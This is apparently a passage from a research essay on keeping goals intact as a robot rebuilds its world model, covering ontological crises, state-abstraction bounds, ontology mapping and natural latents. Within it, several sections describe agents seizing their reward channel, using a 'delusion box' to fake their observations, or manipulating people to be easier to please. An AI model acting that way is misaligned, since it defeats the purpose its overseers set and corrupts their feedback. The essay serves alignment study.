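# Aligning agents that build their own state representations through development

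## How an agent can change its own description of the world

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. In most systems, a designer decides in advance how the agent will describe its situation, including what it measures, which objects it tracks and which differences it can register. Researchers in developmental robotics, a field that borrows ideas from how infants learn, want robots that revise this description as they gain experience. This makes it harder to give such a robot an objective, because people write the objective in terms of a description that the robot later changes.

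Suppose a household robot arrives with a camera and simple software that detects patches of colour. Its owner asks it to keep the fruit sorted. The robot can represent only coloured blobs, so an engineer turns the request into a rule: red blobs go in the left crate and green ones in the right. The kitchen holds red apples and limes, and the rule works. Over months of handling fruit, the robot comes to describe the same scene in terms of objects, kinds and ripeness. Then someone brings home green apples, which match the limes in colour but are the same kind of fruit as the red apples. If the owner wanted the fruit sorted so they could eat the ripe pieces first, neither crate is obviously right. The robot now has better concepts for carrying out the request than it had when it received it, but the request doesn't determine which of those concepts it refers to.

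### States, rewards and representations

The standard formal model of such an agent is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a) that assigns a number to taking action a in state s. A policy is a rule for choosing actions given the state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1 and gives earlier rewards more weight. For the fruit robot, a state might be a list of blobs with their colours and positions, an action might be a movement of the arm, and the reward might be minus one for each blob in the wrong crate.

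A real robot receives observations, such as camera images, rather than a state in this sense, and has to turn them into something it can use to make decisions. Its state representation is the set of variables it uses to describe its situation when it learns, predicts and acts. Often these variables are computed by a neural network, in which case they are called latents, and the part of the network that computes them from observations is called the encoder. Echchahed and Castro write the encoder as a function φ from a sequence of observations to a short vector of numbers, and the policy then acts on the vector alone. Their example is a self-driving car, which needs the positions and speeds of other vehicles but can ignore the colour of the buildings. Unneeded information in the vector slows learning, but the agent can never find the best policy if the vector leaves out information it needs.

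Dropping the colour of buildings is an example of abstraction, a mapping that groups or compresses detailed states into fewer units. "Apple" is an abstraction over a very large number of images. Whether an abstraction is good depends on the task. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) points out that a logo may be irrelevant to whether a cup will spill but essential for identifying a chemical reagent.

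Many agents also learn a world model, which the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) defines as a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The alignment literature often calls the same thing an "ontology", emphasizing which states and objects the model contains.

### The loop that rebuilds the representation

*DREAM Architecture* (Doncieux, Bredeche and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest account of how a robot might replace its own state representation. It comes from DREAM, a European research project on robots that learn without a fixed list of tasks, and it describes a robot's behaviour as three loops that run at different speeds. In the operational loop, the robot applies a policy it already has, as when the fruit robot drops a red blob into the left crate. In the slower learning loop, it acquires a new policy while its states and actions keep their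 definitions, as when the fruit robot works out how to grip blobs that roll away. In the redescription loop, the slowest, it builds new state and action spaces, as when the fruit robot starts treating blobs as apples and limes.

The project took the term representational redescription from Annette Karmiloff-Smith's work on how children reorganise what they know. An earlier paper from the project, *Open-Ended Learning* (2018), formally defines it as a process that uses an agent's existing representations to build the state and action spaces of a Markov decision process in which the agent can solve a given task. Even the raw flow of sensor readings and motor commands counts as a representation, so the process always has something to start from.

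Designers have a practical reason to want an agent that can change its own description of the world. Learning is fast with a small set of discrete states and can be impractically slow with a large continuous one, so engineers usually tailor the state space to the task, which they can only do if they know the task in advance. Doncieux and colleagues assume that no single state and action space can cover everything a versatile robot will meet. They list the guesses built into any ready-made perception system, such as whether shape or motion matters, whether there are objects at all, and whether those objects deform. Representing a scene as blobs of colour works well for telling red apples from limes, but poorly for telling a bruise from a shadow. Their cautionary example is the robot vacuum cleaner. Engineers have spent years tuning it for one job and companies have sold millions, yet many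 buyers stop using it because its behaviour doesn't suit their home.

When an agent builds its own states, the connection between a reward and what it was for becomes looser. In a textbook problem, the designer supplies the reward value and fixes which state it belongs to, but a robot that builds its own states gets only the value. *Open-Ended Learning* therefore separates the observed reward r(t), the value received at a given moment, from the reward function R(s), which the agent must construct by linking those values to states it has built. Doncieux and colleagues treat finding "the state space that best explains the observation" as a separate challenge.

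Several state spaces may explain the observation equally well. Suppose the owner presses a button each evening when the crates look right. As long as every apple in the house is red, a state space based on colour and one based on kind of fruit both predict the button presses perfectly, so the robot cannot use its rewards to choose between them. *Open-Ended Learning* lists four requirements for the spaces an agent builds: they should make the reward predictable, let the agent control its state, keep its path through the states predictable, and allow learning to converge on a rewarding policy. All four concern prediction and control, and an agent could meet them with variables that correspond to nothing its owner had in mind. In this framework, task rewards alone are not enough to drive redescription, so the agent also has intrinsic motivation, a learning signal it generates itself, such as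 novelty or growing competence. Part of what shapes the robot's description of the world is therefore unrelated to the request for fruit.

This technology is not yet mature. DREAM's robots built state spaces for simple tasks such as pressing a button on a table. *Physical AI*, which reviews developmental robotics up to October 2026, finds that researchers have typically demonstrated the field's mechanisms separately and over short periods. The fruit robot goes through the whole sequence in one kitchen, which is more than those demonstrations have shown.

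### Where people can attach an objective

An engineer who expects the representation to change can attach the objective to the raw reward signal instead, here the evening button. The signal survives any redescription because, as De Blanc (2011) notes in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, the set of possible sequences of percepts stays the same when the rest of an agent's ontology changes. But the signal is only a stand-in for the fact people care about. *Environmental goals*, an entry in Arbital, a wiki on AI alignment, describes an agent that receives a button press whenever there is a real apricot on a plate. Training teaches the agent to bring about the percept, and a capable enough agent can also get that percept in other ways, such as by taking over the reward channel. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make the point more generally in *Advanced Artificial Agents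 Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Their idealised agent can never separate the message (the reward) from its referent (whatever pleased us), because no observation can rule out that sending the reward was itself what pleased us.

By contrast, people can read and check a goal written in variables that the designer has named, such as "kind" or "left crate". De Blanc treats this as a precondition for writing a goal by hand. But naming a variable doesn't give the machine its meaning. Someone still has to ground the name by tying it to things the agent can perceive and affect, and this can go wrong even for plain words. In *GRAIL* (2026), agents learn their own versions of spatial concepts from their environment, and the system compares these with generic definitions from a large language model, partly to stop agents from systematically confusing "left" with "right".

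Learned latents need no names, and they work directly on camera images. An agent can also use them to set its own goals. In *Imagine Beyond!*, Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2025) study agents that pick a random point in latent space as a goal and act until the encoding of what they observe is close to it. The encoder keeps training on whatever the agent encounters, so the meaning of a given code "continuously evolves". A delayed copy of the encoder can make the policy more stable. But freezing the encoder permanently would stop it from learning from new kinds of data, which Castanet and colleagues consider essential to exploring the environment.

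A related system, *RAIL* (2026), addresses the same drift by penalising encoder updates that alter the policy's outputs. This keeps the behaviour steady on the observations it checks but doesn't constrain what any single latent represents. *Physical AI* explains why engineers tolerate this: changing the latent coordinates doesn't make predictions worse, provided that everything that uses the latents changes in step. A goal such as "keep latent 14 high" also uses the latents, so if nobody updates it, it becomes meaningless even though the robot still predicts very well.

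Language could avoid these problems if the words steer the robot's actions, because the owner can say "sort the fruit" without knowing anything about the robot's internals, and can say it again after they change. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. They kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object, also visible and within reach. In simulation, the policies went for the old object in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of trials and for the newly named one in 0.5 to 13.0 percent. On physical robots, the two policies tested completed the task with the old object 74.2 and 90.8 percent of the time. Yet probes, small models trained to read a concept from a network's internal activity, recovered the newly named object accurately, so the information was in the network even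 though the familiar scene mostly determined the action.

These policies do respond to language. When Jiang and colleagues swapped the instruction for a random sentence, one policy's success on a group of goal-based tasks fell from 98.0 to 11.7 percent. Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, traced the effect of altered instructions inside two of the same models. Empty instructions and directional words had a large effect, while rephrasing the instruction or naming an absent object had comparatively little. That is a concern for the fruit robot, because "apples" and "limes" are object words.

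Developers also turn language into a reward by training a model to score camera images against an instruction. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used such a model to train a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened a different drawer rose by 10.9, which a developer watching only the success rate would have missed. Training on the simulator's record of completed tasks raised success without a clear rise in wrong-drawer failures. On a physical arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 percent of trials to 24.2 percent. Most failed attempts make little progress and score badly, but opening the wrong drawer looks like progress and scores well, so training pushed the robot towards opening wrong drawers as well as the right one.

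### Three ways to lose the goal

When the fruit robot ends up putting green apples in with the limes, at least three quite different things may have happened.

The goal may have become undefined. The engineer's rule scores every arrangement of blobs, so if the robot's new states contain objects and no blobs, the rule gives none of them a score. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses the goal of making diamond to separate two sources of the difficulty. People may not know what carbon ultimately consists of, or they may know exactly and still be unable to find diamond in the agent's model of the world. The fruit robot has the second problem, because people know what a lime is but not which of the robot's internal variables track limes.

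Ordinary software may not raise an error when a goal is undefined. For example, a routine that counts misplaced blobs will return zero, a perfect score, if it finds no blobs at all.

The goal may instead have come to refer to something else without any visible sign. The rule still runs on a variable the engineer once labelled "red", but that variable now tracks ripeness, for example, because ripeness is more useful for the robot's predictions. As long as all the apples in the house are ripe and red, the scores look the same as before. The LessWrong entry *ontology identification* warns that this can happen even with diamond, which has a crisp definition in terms of bonds between carbon atoms, because the agent's representation of "carbon atoms" may change over time. The drifting codes that Castanet and colleagues describe are a working example. Detecting such a change requires a record of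 what the variable responded to earlier, since its current output doesn't show that anything has changed.

The goal may also have been tied to the wrong thing from the start. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then put it in mazes that held a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time. The reward had been correct throughout training, and the agent had not learned anything new between training and test, so redescription played no part. "Yellow" and "line" had always appeared together in training. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues something other than the intended objective. The robot policies that reached for the old object fit the same pattern, since robot datasets often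 pair one scene with one target repeatedly.

Each of these failures needs a different repair. An undefined goal has to be translated into the new states, and a drifting goal needs someone to keep track of the variable it depends on. When a goal is tied to the wrong thing, more varied training can help a lot. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to run to the right-hand end of a video-game level, where a coin always lay during training, and ignored the coin when it lay elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced this failure. Similarly, adding a few green apples to the fruit robot's training would teach it to sort by kind, but wouldn't help if the meaning of its "kind" variable shifted six months later.

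## Theory: when a goal can be carried from one world model to another

Translating a goal into new states is easiest when we already know how they correspond to the old ones. Research on state abstraction studies this case. A designer merges some states of a detailed Markov decision process and asks whether an agent that plans with the smaller model will still behave well in the detailed one. A function φ maps each detailed state to the merged state that contains it.

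### Merging states while keeping the reward

Bisimulation is the strictest rule for merging states. In the version that Dean and Givan describe, the designer sorts the states into blocks so that, for every action, all the states in a block have the same probability of leading to any given block. If the states in a block also give the same reward, the agent can treat the block as one state and lose nothing. The fruit robot could merge all the states that differ only in the kitchen's wallpaper, because the wallpaper affects neither the fruit nor the score.

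*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) compares bisimulation with four looser rules for merging states. One preserves the value of every action under every policy. Another preserves only Q*(s, a), the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. A third preserves the best action and its value, and the loosest preserves only the best action. A short follow-up, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman), reports that planning in the merged model yields an optimal policy for the detailed one under every rule except the loosest. Two states can share a best action but differ greatly in value, and an agent that has merged them misjudges whether they are worth reaching.

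In their example, an agent moves around a small grid. It can also change a colour setting and a counter, but doing so costs points and never helps. A rule that preserves Q* has to keep the colour, because the cost of changing it depends on its current value. A rule that preserves the best action and its value can drop the colour, since the best plan never changes it. A rule that preserves only the best action also drops the agent's vertical position, and planning with the remaining coordinate produces a worse policy.

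Exact matches between states are rare. In a randomly generated test world with 100 states, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, found no two states with identical optimal values, so exact merging saved nothing. They therefore merge states whose Q* values differ by at most a small number ε for every action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the resulting policy loses at most

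2ε / (1 − γ)²

of expected return, whichever state the agent starts from. The proof builds this up in stages. Merging shifts the estimated value of any action by at most ε/(1 − γ). The action that looks best in the merged model can therefore fall short of the true best by up to twice that amount, because the model may overrate one and underrate the other. The agent can repeat the mistake at every step, and adding up the discounted losses contributes the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

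With γ = 0.95, the value used in the experiments, the largest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. If ε is 0.005, the agent loses at most 2 × 0.005 × 400 = 4, a fifth of that maximum. At ε = 0.025, the bound reaches 20 and no longer rules out any possible loss. Actual losses can be much smaller than the bound. In a task where a taxi collects and delivers passengers, merging states with ε between 0.02 and 0.025 did not reduce the value. Larger ε did, because the merged states had lost information the agent needed to complete the task.

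The bound is far weaker, and grows with the number of states, if the designer compares states by their rewards and transition probabilities, as bisimulation does, instead of by their Q* values. With 100 states and the same γ, the formula of Abel and colleagues guarantees something only if the rewards and transition probabilities of merged states match to within about 0.000013, and an engineer is unlikely to know a kitchen that precisely.

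All of these guarantees apply only to the reward the designer used when merging the states, but a robot that compresses its states during development has to do so before it knows everything its owner will ask for. Another of the test worlds is a grid ten rows high and four columns wide, where the agent earns reward by reaching the top. Every cell in a row is equally good, so the 40 states can be merged into 10 without any loss for this goal. If the owner later asks the agent to keep to the left-hand column, the merged model can't represent the request because it no longer has columns. Bisimulation would have merged the columns too. It can still handle any new reward that is the same for every state in a block, but not one that varies within a block.

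### Working out the correspondence afterwards

An agent in an ontological crisis is not given φ, and its new model may be finer than its old one. De Blanc proposed a way to work out φ from the two models alone.

The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent sends a motor symbol such as "left", the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol. For each motor symbol x, a matrix Tˣ holds the transition probabilities, and a matrix A holds the probability of each sensor symbol in each state. The old model has T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ˣ and A₁. Both models use the same motor and sensor symbols.

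The map φ runs from new states to old ones. It gives each new state s a probability distribution over the old states it might correspond to, and s then inherits their average utility:

U(φ(s)) = Σᵢ φ(i | s) U(i)

where i runs over the old states. To find φ, de Blanc introduces a second map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and looks for the pair that lets each model stand in for the other. Take a new state, use φ to turn it into old states, let the old model predict the effect of action x, and turn the result back with φ⁻¹. The answer should agree with what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

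The measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q). It is zero when two probability distributions are identical and becomes large when q gives a low probability to something that p makes likely. The method adds up the divergences of the matrix columns and minimises the total:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each sensor term, which makes the matrix dimensions disagree. The version here follows the paper's verbal description.)

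De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. In the old model the corridor has four cells, and the agent can move left or right. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between, and its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four cells have utilities 0, 0, 0 and 1. Then the agent discovers that the corridor has five cells. A simple search from random starting points, repeated ten times, produced this as its best φ:

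| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **U(φ(s))** | **0** | **0** | **0** | **0** | **1** |

Each column describes one new cell. The new middle cell is split almost evenly between the two old middle cells, and each of the others matches a single old cell. Only old cell 4 has any utility, so multiplying each column by the old utilities gives the row for old cell 4. The right-hand end keeps its utility of 1 and every other new cell gets 0, as most people would expect.

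This is an easy test, though, because the agent can see when it is at the right-hand end, so the sensor terms determine that column without the transitions. There was little risk of losing a goal that could equally well have been a sensor reading. Suppose the goal had instead been to stand in old cell 2, perhaps because it contained a charging socket. The same φ would give the five new cells utilities of 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0, so the agent would get about half the full utility for standing in the middle of the corridor. Whether that makes sense depends on where the socket is, and neither model includes the socket.

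Translating a state into the other model and back also loses information. The round trip returns either of the old middle cells to itself with probability of about 0.85, but returns the new middle cell to itself with probability of only 0.276, because the old model has only four cells. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and leaves continuous models and replaced sensors as open questions. Researchers who compare trained neural networks do fit maps between continuous latent spaces, but even a very good fit would not remove the difficulty with the charging socket.

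### States that differ only in what people want

A small example makes this difficulty precise. Suppose the fruit robot's owner wants fair-trade apples, and the engineer's model has three states: the gripper is empty, it holds a fair-trade apple, or it holds an ordinary one. If the gripper is empty, the action "pick" fills it with a fair-trade or an ordinary apple, each with probability one half. If the gripper is full, "pick" does nothing. The action "release" empties the gripper. The robot's only sensor reports whether the gripper is full. Holding a fair-trade apple has utility 1, and the other two states have utility 0.

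If the robot gets a new model with the same three-state structure and no labels, one choice of φ matches the two kinds of apple correctly and another swaps them. The robot values fair-trade apples under the correct match but ordinary apples under the swapped one. Both choices make every term of the formula zero, which is the best possible score, so a better search algorithm couldn't choose between them. Adding labels wouldn't help either, because de Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the models.

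In practice, a robot that compresses its experience would probably have one state for a full gripper. The best φ then divides that state equally between the engineer's two states, so holding either kind of apple gets a utility of one half. The robot will still pick up apples, and its score will look reasonable, but it no longer has a reason to prefer the kind its owner asked for.

Reward-preserving abstraction avoids this trap because the designer knows the reward of every detailed state and doesn't merge states with different rewards. In the translation problem, the designer doesn't know the utility of the new states, so can't use it to guide the fit. The missing distinction must come from something besides the two models, such as labels on some of the apples or a person who can answer questions about them.

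The method can also find a match where none exists. Each column of φ has to add up to 1, so every new state corresponds to some mixture of old ones, however poor the fit. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, gives the example of an agent asked to find someone's sister when that person has no sister. As the agent learns more, it should conclude that the goal rests on a mistake. Pärnpuu distinguishes such "warrantless goals" from changes in how finely a model divides the world and from changes in context, such as a pointing finger being neutral in one culture and insulting in another. Comparing transition probabilities suits changes in level of detail, but it helps little when the goal's object turns out not to exist or when the same gesture takes on a new meaning.

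### Goals about percepts and goals about the learned model

A goal defined over percepts, like the fruit robot's evening button, still applies after any change of model. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent with unlimited computing power, has such a goal because it maximises the numbers arriving on a reward channel. De Blanc rejects this approach because the reward signal is only a proxy.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau turned this complaint into a formal argument, which Hibbard (2012) sets out in *Model-based Utility Functions*. They imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. With the box, a reward-seeking agent can give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Without it, the agent earns a lower average reward, r. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box being real. Using the box is worth at least P, and leaving it alone is worth at most rP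 + (1 − P). If r is 0.8, the box is the better choice once P exceeds about 0.83, and the agent can raise P by exploring. The argument doesn't depend on how the agent models the world, so a better representation won't protect it.

Hibbard proposed instead that the agent infer a model of its environment from its observations and actions, then compute utility from the states of that model. Since nobody knows in advance what the model will contain, the designer writes a specification, and an algorithm searches the model for whatever fits it. The specification could be a verbal description, a set of images or a mathematical condition. Hibbard's method repeats this search with the original specification each time the model changes, whereas De Blanc's translates old states into new ones.

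In the worked example, the environment has three on/off variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The variable s turns on if exactly one of r and v was on, and off otherwise, except that with probability 0.01 it takes the opposite value. The agent sees s and v and must guess the third variable. Its goal assigns a value of 1 whenever the guess equals "the environment variable that is not observed", but at the start the agent doesn't know that r exists.

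The agent can infer from its observations that the environment has a variable it can't see. The two variables it can see usually run through a cycle of seven steps, but two on/off variables have only four combinations, so they can't track seven steps alone. The agent can also overwrite both readings, which serves as its delusion box. When it does so for a few steps and then stops, the cycle has usually continued as if uninterrupted, so something in the environment must have tracked its position. The shortest model that explains all this has three environment variables, exactly one of them unobserved, and the specification matches it.

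Hibbard proves that this agent won't use its delusion box. The agent does better when it can guess r accurately, which requires seeing s and v because occasional random changes soon make old observations unreliable. The result depends on that randomness, since in a fully predictable environment an agent with an accurate model could stop watching without losing anything. Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove the result for agents in general.

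For a robot that keeps revising its model, the weak point is matching the goal's specification to each new model. Hibbard assumes an algorithm can do this but doesn't describe one. If a later model contains two unobserved variables, "the variable that is not observed" fits both, and if it contains none, the goal has nothing to refer to. In that case the agent may fail, or keep learning in case a match appears. The designer can detect an empty or ambiguous match, whereas the corridor method offers no such check for a missing sister. It is harder to detect a specification that fits exactly one thing, but the wrong one.

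In his later book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) argues that no set of rules can adequately describe people's values, so an agent should learn them statistically. An agent could exploit this by making people easier to please. To prevent this, Hibbard proposes a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another. The agent's actions then can't change the standard by which outcomes are judged, but the agent still has to identify the people in its model.

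### Finding diamonds in an unfamiliar model

Arbital's diamond example shows that specifying a goal takes more than defining it in physical terms. Diamond is carbon whose atoms are each bound to four other carbon atoms, but AIXI cannot use this definition. It considers every computer program that could be producing its inputs, and no general procedure can examine an arbitrary program and count the diamonds it represents. This is the problem of unknown representation: a program may accurately model every atom in a jewellery shop, but in a format nobody can read.

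A designer might respond by allowing only models in a known format. Arbital describes a hypothetical variant of AIXI, called AIXI-atomic, that considers only universes made of classical atoms. AIXI-atomic represents each carbon atom as a type-6 object with a list of the atoms it is bound to, and its utility function counts type-6 objects bound to exactly four others. The goal is therefore defined for every hypothesis the agent can consider.

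The design fails anyway because the real universe isn't made of classical atoms, a difficulty called the problem of unknown substrate. The agent will eventually see experiments that reveal nuclear and quantum effects, and it has to explain them with the hypotheses it has. The simplest is that a giant computer, built out of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary universe that houses the computer. We don't know how it would behave in the real one. In effect, the agent cares only about diamonds made of indivisible carbon atoms, which don't exist.

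People would expect a sensible agent to conclude that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, and to keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and gives no formula for it. De Blanc's map is a candidate for small models, but applying it here would require listing every state of classical and quantum physics.

Physics can't settle some of these choices. After discovering neutrons, the agent learns that carbon-14 atoms have eight of them instead of the usual six, and that they form the same bonds but weigh more. The old definition doesn't determine whether they count, because whoever wrote it didn't know about neutrons. Arbital compares this to asking how much moral weight a chimpanzee has once we know which parts of a human mind it shares. People could know all the facts about brains and still disagree. The fruit robot faces a more everyday version of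 the problem when it learns to tell crab apples from eating apples, since its owner's request for "apples" may or may not have included both.

Arbital suggests, as one direction for research, a program that searches the agent's model for things that fit a description of carbon and repeats the search after every change. The designer would have to understand the model's format well enough to write it. The program could also look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, which requires a model that represents causes explicitly. When several candidates fit, the agent could ask its programmers. But it has to find the programmers in its model too, and if it represents them as made of classical atoms, it will be unable to find either them or the diamonds once its model no longer contains such atoms.

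New physics is an extreme case. According to Arbital, the problem should appear long before an agent discovers any, when it finds a more efficient way to represent the same diamonds. The fruit robot's switch from blobs to objects is much closer to this earlier case.

One commenter on the Arbital page argues that the whole difficulty is an artefact of the diamond example, which tempts designers to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it. The commenter thinks nobody would seriously attempt this with human values. On this view, if an agent originally learned from experience what a programmer is, it can apply the same learning process under its new physics, and its idea of a programmer should adjust along with everything else. The commenter does accept that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem. The argument about relearning seems right for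 concepts that leave plenty of evidence. A robot that learned "apple" from hundreds of labelled examples can go back to them after changing its representation. The argument is weaker when the examples fit two concepts equally well, as with the fair-trade apples or a household where every apple is red. The same ambiguity then returns when the agent relearns from those examples, and it may resolve it differently under the new representation.

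### Whether separate learners arrive at the same concepts

Much of this difficulty would disappear if any capable learner in our world ended up with concepts close to our own. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis makes roughly that claim. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay arguing against the hypothesis, describes it as the view that some compact summaries of the world are so useful for prediction that a wide variety of minds should converge on them. The hypothesis matters for goals because of what alignment researchers call the pointers problem. According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, human values take as their inputs the latent variables of human world models, such as people or fruit, and not the exact state of every particle. An agent can act on those values only if it can recover those variables from its own model.

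In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out when this recovery is guaranteed to be possible. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent chooses a latent variable to explain the connection between the two parts. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

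For the fruit robot, let X₁ be a photograph of a crate in the morning and X₂ a photograph in the evening. During the day people rummage in the crate and move the fruit around, but they take nothing out. Assume that pieces of the same kind look alike and that every piece is visible. The number of apples and limes then has two properties:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent. Once we know what the crate contains, the morning photograph tells us nothing more about the evening one, because the rummaging has scrambled the positions.
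- **Redundancy:** each of X₁ and X₂ is enough by itself to determine the latent. We can count the apples and limes in either photograph.

A latent is natural if it mediates between X₁ and X₂ and is also redundant. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's and Bob's latents both mediate between X₁ and X₂, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's exactly when hers is also redundant.

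Bob's latent must contain all the information the two photographs share, because it mediates between them. The counts can be read off either photograph, so they are part of that shared information, and Bob's latent must determine them. For the converse, Bob could use the whole morning photograph as his latent, or the whole evening one, since each trivially mediates. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to compute it from either photograph alone, which is the definition of redundancy.

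The function from Bob's latent to Alice's serves as de Blanc's φ. If Alice is the owner and Bob is the robot, the robot can evaluate a utility function defined on fruit counts by first mapping its latent to the owner's. The theorem also covers de Blanc's opening example of an ontological crisis, in which an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature replaces classical physics with quantum physics. Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable chunk is enough to determine the temperature, and distant chunks are independent given the temperature. A goal about temperature should therefore carry over to the quantum model, as long as that model makes the same predictions about the chunks and fully accounts for what they have in common.

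The theorem guarantees that a latent contains certain information, but not that the information is in a usable format. Bob's latent can be an entire photograph, which determines the counts of fruit, but someone still has to build a system that counts the fruit. Wentworth and Lorell likewise note that agents have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. So the theorem can show that diamonds are recoverable from a model, but it does not solve the problem of finding how the model represents them.

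Real variables are rarely perfectly redundant, so the theorem also has an approximate form. A Kullback–Leibler divergence, ε_med, measures how far mediation fails. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the uncertainty in bits that remains about the latent after seeing one of the observables. With two observables, the uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell test this on a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, flipped in two batches of 1,000. Suppose Alice's latent is the first batch's majority, meaning whether heads or tails came up more often, and Bob's is the coin's bias. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, so knowing the second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent. The first batch's majority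 is therefore a function of the bias to within about 0.12 bits. If that uncertainty is spread evenly, an agent that uses the bias to predict the majority will be wrong less than 2 percent of the time.

Nearly all of the translation error comes from coins that are close to fair, whose bias barely helps predict the majority. The bound is an average over the coins the agents expect to meet, and an agent that acts on its goal can change which coins those are. If it has reason to seek out nearly fair coins, it will meet the ones for which the translation fails most often. The bound in Abel and colleagues avoids this weakness because it holds for every starting state, but it requires knowing the reward.

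The requirement that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is also hard for a developing agent to meet, because agents often replace a model when it predicts badly. In the corridor, the four-cell and five-cell models predict different numbers of steps from one end to the other. The theorem applies only to the parts of the world that the old model already predicted correctly, and the error terms above don't account for small differences in prediction elsewhere.

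Some evidence suggests that learners converge. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every conceivable meaning, and that engineers can sometimes merge separately trained neural networks. The evidence from networks is hard to interpret because today's models learn largely from text and pictures that people made, which may be why their categories match ours and each other's. A robot that forms its categories by handling objects would be a better test because it has less of that common background.

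Even where learners converge, people may value things that aren't natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell say that some pairs of observables have no natural latent, not even an approximate one. Fair-trade status appears in neither photograph of the crate, so redundancy fails and the theorem gives no guarantee. The owner could put stickers on the fair-trade apples so that both photographs show them, but the robot is then sure to have the concept "apple with a sticker", which no longer matches fair-trade status if someone moves a sticker to another apple.

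Other things that people care about leave evidence only briefly. Suppose the owner's daughter arranged the fruit into a face that morning, and the owner would like it left alone. The face appears in the morning photograph but not the evening one, so a latent can perfectly explain the connection between the two photographs without including the face. Two photographs taken a minute apart would both show the face, so it would be redundant across that pair. But the guarantee would hold for that pair only if the robot's model fully explained what the two photographs have in common, and a model of how the fruit lay for a few minutes before the robot started work would be of little use for sorting it.

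## Children and animals: fixed drives and changing concepts

Translating a goal from one world model to another can require information that neither model contains, such as labels on some of the apples. Children and young animals must get this information from somewhere, because they keep seeking food, warmth and company while their concepts change. Experiments on children show how they behave when a task stays the same but their understanding of it changes. Experiments on newly hatched chicks show how an inborn drive can attach to something the animal has just learned to recognise.

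### Children who get worse at balancing blocks

Annette Karmiloff-Smith trained in Geneva in the laboratory of Jean Piaget, a founder of developmental psychology. There she and Bärbel Inhelder asked children to balance blocks on a narrow metal bar. As Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder (1974) describe in *If you want to get ahead, get a theory*, some blocks had evenly spread weight and balanced at the middle. Others balanced off-centre because they had a block glued visibly to one end or metal hidden inside it. The researchers interviewed 44 children aged from four and a half to nearly nine and a half, and saw 23 of them again about a year later. (The paper's total of 67 children seems to count those 23 twice.)

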